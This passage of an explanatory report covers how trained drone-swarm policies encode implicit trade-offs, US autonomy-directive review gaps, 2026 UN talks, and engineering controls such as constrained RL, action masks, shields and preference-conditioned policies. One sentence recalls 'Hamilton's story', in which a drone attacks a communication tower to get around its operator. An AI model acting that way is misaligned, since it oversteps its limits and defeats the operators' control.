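None of these provisions mentions priorities or rejected alternatives. A swarm's control screen could satisfy the interface rule by showing every drone's task and battery level, without indicating what the policy would sacrifice if a drone were lost. Whether that display would give commanders enough understanding of how the autonomy works depends on how strictly reviewers read the rule.

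The directive also allows a trade-off. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging, but it gives no number for an acceptable level. In a trained policy, the reward and the training determine much of that trade-off, so the people who approve the system need evidence of how it behaves when pursuing the mission increases the risk to others.

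The directive's strictest review may not cover task allocation. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even if software ranks them and decides when to fire. A policy that only divides an operator's chosen targets among armed drones could therefore count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, even though its implicit trade-offs affect ranking and timing. The general rules on design and testing would still apply. Unarmed drones, such as relay or reconnaissance aircraft, fall outside the directive.

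The testing rules fit trained policies better. Tests must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior, and for systems with AI they must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Retraining a policy to change its priorities could also require another review before development and before fielding, if the new algorithms differ enough from those in an earlier senior approval.

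This text may soon be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September, and annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". There appear to be no public reports of a new version, but the department may still have issued one. In the same period, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

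Commanders may need more of that confidence under unpublished doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine. The document describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If software starts the action, the person monitoring it has less time to ask what else the software could have done and must rely more on knowing its priorities beforehand.

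### The international discussions in 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons sets a standard for how well commanders must understand them. On November 21, 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

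The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closest to proposing a requirement that people understand autonomous weapons. After the conference, it repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on systems that directly target people. Its 2021 position paper describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

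That test concerns a weapon's effects, so a policy wouldn't fail it merely because nobody can list its mission weights. An armed drone that stays within a small area and attacks one kind of object might have predictable effects even if its choice of route is unexplained. A swarm that chooses among targets near civilians would be harder to defend under the test, because its effects depend on how it weighs mission success against harm to bystanders.

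## Keeping limits and priorities adjustable

A commander may want to set a limit, such as a zone that no drone may enter, or change a priority, such as putting site B ahead of site A. An ordinary trained policy has no way to take either instruction. Engineers can build in both kinds of control. They can also measure a policy's implicit trade-offs directly instead of inferring them from the reward.

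### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps limits separate from the reward. At each step the simulator returns a reward and also a cost, such as 1 whenever a drone enters a restricted corridor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the problem as

maximize the expected return, while the expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. A commander can state d directly, for example as 0.1 entries per mission, and nobody has to guess how large a penalty would achieve it.

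The training program finds the penalty itself. In the standard method, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026) adapts for teams of agents, the policy learns to maximize

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The number λ, called the multiplier, changes after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), but never below 0

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

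Suppose a lone drone has to report on A. The direct route earns 3 but crosses a corridor used by crewed aircraft, which incurs a cost of 1. A detour has no cost but earns only 2 because the report arrives late. The limit is 0.1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. The drone crosses every time at first, so λ rises by 0.09 per round. After 12 rounds λ is 1.08, which makes crossing worth 3 − 1.08 = 1.92, and the drone switches to the detour. λ then falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 1, and the drone crosses again. After that, λ stays close to 1.

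The multiplier is therefore a learned weight. At λ = 1, the policy gives up one point of return to avoid one crossing. Engineers can read this number after training and tell the commander how much return is lost to the limit. In the example, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.1 to the average return. But the multiplier covers only the constraints that the designers listed, so it does not show how the policy trades off A against B.

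A limit on average cost also allows individual violations. The best policy in the example crosses the corridor at random on one mission in ten, for an average return of 2.1, and each crossing is a full violation. The survey notes that a policy sometimes has to mix its actions like this to meet a limit exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem within a single flight, where an agent can break a rule at some moments and still keep its total cost below the threshold. A limit of zero would rule out crossings in principle, but a trained policy may still cross because training only approximates the best policy.

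*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the cost averaged over all training rounds meets the limit in the long run, provided λ grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The drone in the example meets the limit on average, since it crosses in about one round out of ten. But engineers deploy the policy from a single round, which either always crosses or never does. The paper also proves that the policy meets the limit if training settles at a stable point, but engineers still need to measure the cost of the policy they intend to fly.

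A shared cost brings back the credit assignment problem, because a drone far from the corridor would be penalized for a teammate's crossing. *SafeDiSTL* divides the shared cost among agents and time steps when it updates their policies, but uses the undivided total to adjust the multiplier.

Changing the limit normally means training again. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this with a λ that the researchers set by hand after training, so one trained model can produce a range of compromises between the objective and the constraint. A commander can adjust λ, but it is measured in points of reward per violation. Someone would first have to run the model at many settings to find the one that gives 0.1 crossings per mission.

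### Removing forbidden actions

A hard constraint is a limit that drones may not break, however much reward they would earn by breaking it. Designers can enforce one with action masking, which ReLeGSim's team used to keep units on their routes. Suppose a policy network gives the moves north, stay and south scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the program converts to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If moving north would enter a forbidden zone, an action mask removes that move before the drone chooses, whatever its score, and the probabilities of stay and south become about 73% and 27%.

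Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms*, applied a mask to three simulated drones that provide radio service to nine moving users over three channels. Each drone decides whom to serve on which channel, how much power to use and where to fly. The mask allows each user only one drone and one channel, and each drone only one user per channel. Once drone 1 serves user 1 on channel 1, the mask reduces the 81 combinations of user, drone and channel to 64.

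The drones used about 25% less energy than they did under two comparison methods, 14.88 kilojoules against 19.86 and 19.88. Sun and colleagues report no run without the mask, so the mask's contribution to this saving is unclear. They credit the mask for the even service all three methods gave users. Even the comparison method that never updated its policy scored 0.98 on a fairness scale where 1 is perfect, so either the mask produced most of the fairness or the task makes fair service easy.

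The study also requires drones to stay at least 25 meters apart, but nothing in the published method enforces this. The mask applies only to the assignment of users and channels, and the reward measures only fair data rate per unit of energy. Separation is harder to mask because it depends on where the other drones move during the same step. At the study's top speed of 20 meters per second, two drones flying toward each other close 40 meters in one step, so a mask that checked only their current distance could allow a collision.

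A shield is separate software that checks the chosen action and blocks or replaces it if necessary. Suppose two drones on a grid have one empty cell between them. Each is allowed to move into it, but they collide if both do. A shield that has access to both moves can block one of them, but this requires one computer to check every move or the drones to tell each other their choices in time. If each drone instead masks every cell that a teammate could reach, they can't collide there, but neither can use the cell.

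The accuracy of masks and shields depends on the information they use. If each drone's position estimate can be wrong by 3 meters, two drones that appear to be 25 meters apart may be only 19 meters apart. A separation rule then needs a margin of 6 meters, plus more for communication delays, but a wider margin keeps the drones from working close together. A mask for a forbidden zone needs only a map, while a mask that keeps drones away from people needs the people's locations.

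Many instructions can't be written as a list of forbidden moves. Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Operable Pareto Front* that no rule based only on the current step can enforce an energy budget for a whole flight. A shield could track the battery and send a drone home when it has just enough charge left to return. But no single move breaks an instruction such as "don't neglect any site for long" or "accept more risk for an important site", so a shield has no move to block. A mask also blocks only the actions its designers thought of. In Hamilton's story, a mask that protected the operator would still have allowed the attack on the communication tower.

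Commanders can change a mask or shield while drones are flying, but the policy may respond badly to the new rule. Suppose a commander closes a zone between a drone and site A, and the policy was trained without closed zones. At the border, the policy keeps selecting a move north toward the site and the shield keeps replacing that move with staying in place, so the drone hovers until its battery runs low. Training with closed zones in random places would teach the policy to fly around them.

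### Priorities as an input

Designers can also train one policy for many priorities. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Designers keep a separate reward for each objective. At the start of each training episode, the program draws random weights that add up to 1. It gives them to the policy as input and uses them to combine the objectives when evaluating the policy's actions. After training, an operator sets the weights and can change them during a mission without retraining. *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of weights for drones that collect data from sensors.

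Different weights should lead to different outcomes, and the best of these form the Pareto front. An outcome belongs to the front if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A commander who sees the front can choose a result, such as 10% less energy for 30 seconds more delay, without guessing which weights would produce it.

Weighted sums can't reach every point on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on speed and energy saving. None beats another on both, and a commander might well want the balanced one. But with any weights that add up to 1, the balanced policy scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. Weighted sums can't express strict priority either, since enough minor sites will always outweigh site A. New weights also leave the discount factor unchanged, so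 it can still favor a nearer site.

A policy can also take weights as input without responding to them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained policies on three games and tested each with 30 sets of weights. They used a rank correlation to measure whether a higher weight on an objective led to a higher return on it, where 1 means it always did and −1 means it always led to a lower return. In Tetris, higher weights generally led to higher returns, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.87 for the three objectives. In a team battle game, the weight on one objective had almost no effect on its return, with a correlation of 0.06. In Snake, raising the weight on one objective lowered its return, with a correlation of −0.66.

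The most common quality score for such methods, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a method covers, missed these failures. In two of the three games, it ranked an ordinary policy that cannot take weights above the one that could. A commander using such a policy would find that one weight had no effect and another worked backward. The researchers suspect that badly designed rewards caused the backward weight. When they changed the weights in the middle of one Tetris game to favor rotation, the policy soon began rotating pieces much more often.

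### Adjustable trade-offs for drone teams

Liao and colleagues built the most complete example for drones. In their simulation, two drones process computing tasks for ten users on the ground. The researchers used a search program, not reinforcement learning over many weightings, to tune a simple ten-parameter rule for many different compromises between delay and energy use. They then recorded 50,000 flights with these rules, labeled each with the compromise it achieved, and trained a network to imitate the flight that matches a requested compromise. Each setting therefore corresponds to an outcome that a recorded flight achieved.

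Before the decisive tests, they set two requirements. The outcomes had to follow the order of the requested settings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9, and span at least 493 seconds of total delay, 80% of what the original rules covered.

| Method | Rank correlation | Span of delays (seconds) | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 0.93 | 601 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning from the same recorded flights, with weights as input | 0.94 | 413 | No |
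| A separate policy trained for each setting | 0.95 | 396 | No |
| An evolving group of policies | 0.84 | 15 | No |
| An optimizer that solves the problem again for each setting | 0.93 | 606 | Yes |

The optimizer did as well as the network, but it took about 340 seconds of computing to simulate one mission at a new setting, compared with 0.41 seconds for the network and 988 seconds for the separately trained policy. The reinforcement learning method in the second row met both requirements when it learned from a different set of recorded flights, so its failure may be due more to the data than to the method. As in the games, the usual quality score was misleading. The altered version of the network that scored highest on it followed the requested settings poorly, with a correlation of 0.64.

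The operator can also give the network an energy budget. At every step the program subtracts the energy the drones have used and shows the network what is left. When the researchers raised the energy needed to fly by half in mid-flight, the drones finished 0.6% over budget on average, compared with 17% for a fixed rule. But the budget is only a target, and the drones exceeded it in 70% of those flights. Asking for 90% of the budget reduced overruns only from 30.5% to 23.8% of flights, which doesn't support Liao and colleagues' claim that requesting a lower budget gives a one-sided guarantee. A constrained policy retrained for each of three budgets kept closer to those budgets but couldn't accept any others.

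The network also controls both drones centrally, so the study doesn't show whether separate drones, each with a partial view, would coordinate their response to a new setting. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate agents, two or three at a time, on four simple simulated tasks that required balancing success against energy use. The designer sets the team's weights, and each agent learns private weights that serve the team's. In the better version, these private weights change from moment to moment.

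This slightly improved the set of trade-offs the teams achieved. In the task where agents spread out over landmarks, the standard score rose from 1,570 to 1,595, with spreads between runs of about 9 and 20 respectively. But it also makes a team harder for a commander to interpret, because a team told to weigh success and energy equally might include one agent that has learned to give energy most of the weight. The method as described also doesn't give the agents the team's weights as an input, so changing the team's priorities would apparently require new training.

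Some commanders will know what good behavior looks like without being able to put numbers on it. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) learned a reward from human preferences and used it to further train simulated uncrewed boats that defend an island against intruders. The boats then matched the preferences better, and their success rate stayed stable or rose slightly, although one preference appeared to conflict with success. The researchers measured the match with a script written by ChatGPT, which is weaker evidence than asking the people who held the preferences. Because the method requires more training, it can adjust a policy between missions but not during one.

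### Showing what each objective contributed

Reward decomposition estimates each objective's share of a choice. Instead of one value for each action, the network learns one value per objective, and the values add up to the total. In the two-site example, a lone drone that flies to B might have these estimates:

| Choice | Value of the report | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |
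| Site B | 0.77 | −0.10 | 0.67 |

The two sites have nearly equal totals, but the parts show that A's report is worth more than twice as much as the other site's and that the drone is avoiding a collision risk. A commander who knows the airspace near A is clear could overrule the choice. This kind of breakdown helped people in the study by Septon and colleagues.

Xia and Herrmann's critic already computes something similar, with one value per objective and each agent's contribution to each. In the earlier counterfactual baseline example, a drone that chose B while its teammate was at A received a credit of 0.8. Suppose flying to A uses 0.5 units of energy and flying to B uses 1. The same calculation then gives an energy credit of −0.4 for choosing B. A single credit of 0.4 would not show that the drone gained 0.8 in reports and lost 0.4 in energy. But the researchers use these numbers only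 for training, remove the critic before the agents act on their own, and did not show the numbers to anyone in the study.

A breakdown can also mislead. Its estimates come from a network that may be wrong, especially in unfamiliar situations. In methods with a separate critic, the policy doesn't use the critic when it acts, so the critic's estimates may not explain the choice. The parts are also reward terms, which may not match what a commander cares about. For example, if the reward has no term for friendly fire, the breakdown won't have one.

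### Finding the point where the choice flips

Engineers can measure an implicit trade-off without looking inside the network by running pairs of scenarios that differ in one factor. In the two-site example, they would give one drone time for only one site, keep B 5 steps away, and move A outward from 5 steps to 45, two steps at a time. Everything else stays the same, including the battery charge, the wind, the starting position and the simulator's random numbers. With 100 flights at each of the 21 distances, the test takes 2,100 simulated flights.

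The result is the distance at which the drone switches from A to B. By the earlier calculation, the best policy for rewards of 3 for A and 1 for B, with a discount factor of 0.95, switches at about 21 extra steps. If the trained policy switches at 10, it treats A as worth only about 1.7 times as much as B. The commander can use this number without knowing why the policy switches early. Near the switch, 100 flights estimate the percentage of choices for A to within about 10 points.

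The same test works for a policy that takes the weights as an input. If the operator sets the weights to 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, the switch should come at about 0, 21 and 43 extra steps. If it stays at about 21 for all three settings, the weights have no effect on this choice.

Two rewards can lead to the same choices about distance but different choices about risk, so engineers would repeat the test with A as close as B and a growing chance that the report on A fails. If A is worth three times as much as B, the drone should switch to B when the report on A succeeds less than one time in three. Engineers would also move A from north to south, changing nothing else, to check whether the policy had only learned to fly north.

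Liao and colleagues' comparisons are a good example of how to run such tests carefully. They compared methods on the same 100 sets of random conditions, so no method gained an advantage from easier conditions. Before testing a higher flight cost, they confirmed that the modified simulator exactly reproduced the original results when the added cost was zero, to make sure that the modification had changed nothing else.

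The main limitation is coverage. Five factors with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, and testing one factor at a time can miss a choice that depends on a combination of two. A policy might prefer option A when the battery is full and option B when the wind is strong, but do something unexpected when both are true. The measurements also describe one trained policy in one simulator, so engineers have to repeat them after every retraining and check at least a few in flight.

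### Splitting command from control

Splitting a policy into levels may also make it easier to understand, as Selmonaj and colleagues claim for their air-combat system. They logged and counted the orders given by different versions of the software commander, and found that most versions usually chose the nearest opponent, while one chose the most distant opponent more often than the others did.

The researchers call the variation between commanders "challenging to elucidate", since the outcomes depend on the particular fight and on what the lower-level policies do between orders. Orders also don't guarantee the behavior they name, as some aircraft fled under the fight policy. Each order lasts at most about ten simulation steps, roughly one second, so a human following several aircraft would have little time to read or question the orders. The study did not test whether the levels helped people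 understand or predict the system.

Separating the commander from the policies that fly the aircraft may be more useful for control than for explanation. In principle, a person or an optimizer with written mission weights could replace the trained commander. Task allocation would then be as readable and adjustable as in the original two-site example, and learned policies would only fly the aircraft. But an optimizer needs to know what each order is likely to achieve, and the fight policy's willingness to risk an aircraft would still come from its reward. Engineers could estimate both with paired scenarios. Selmonaj and colleagues want to add orders such as "aggressive attacking" and "defending the position", which would let whoever gives the orders choose how much risk an aircraft takes.
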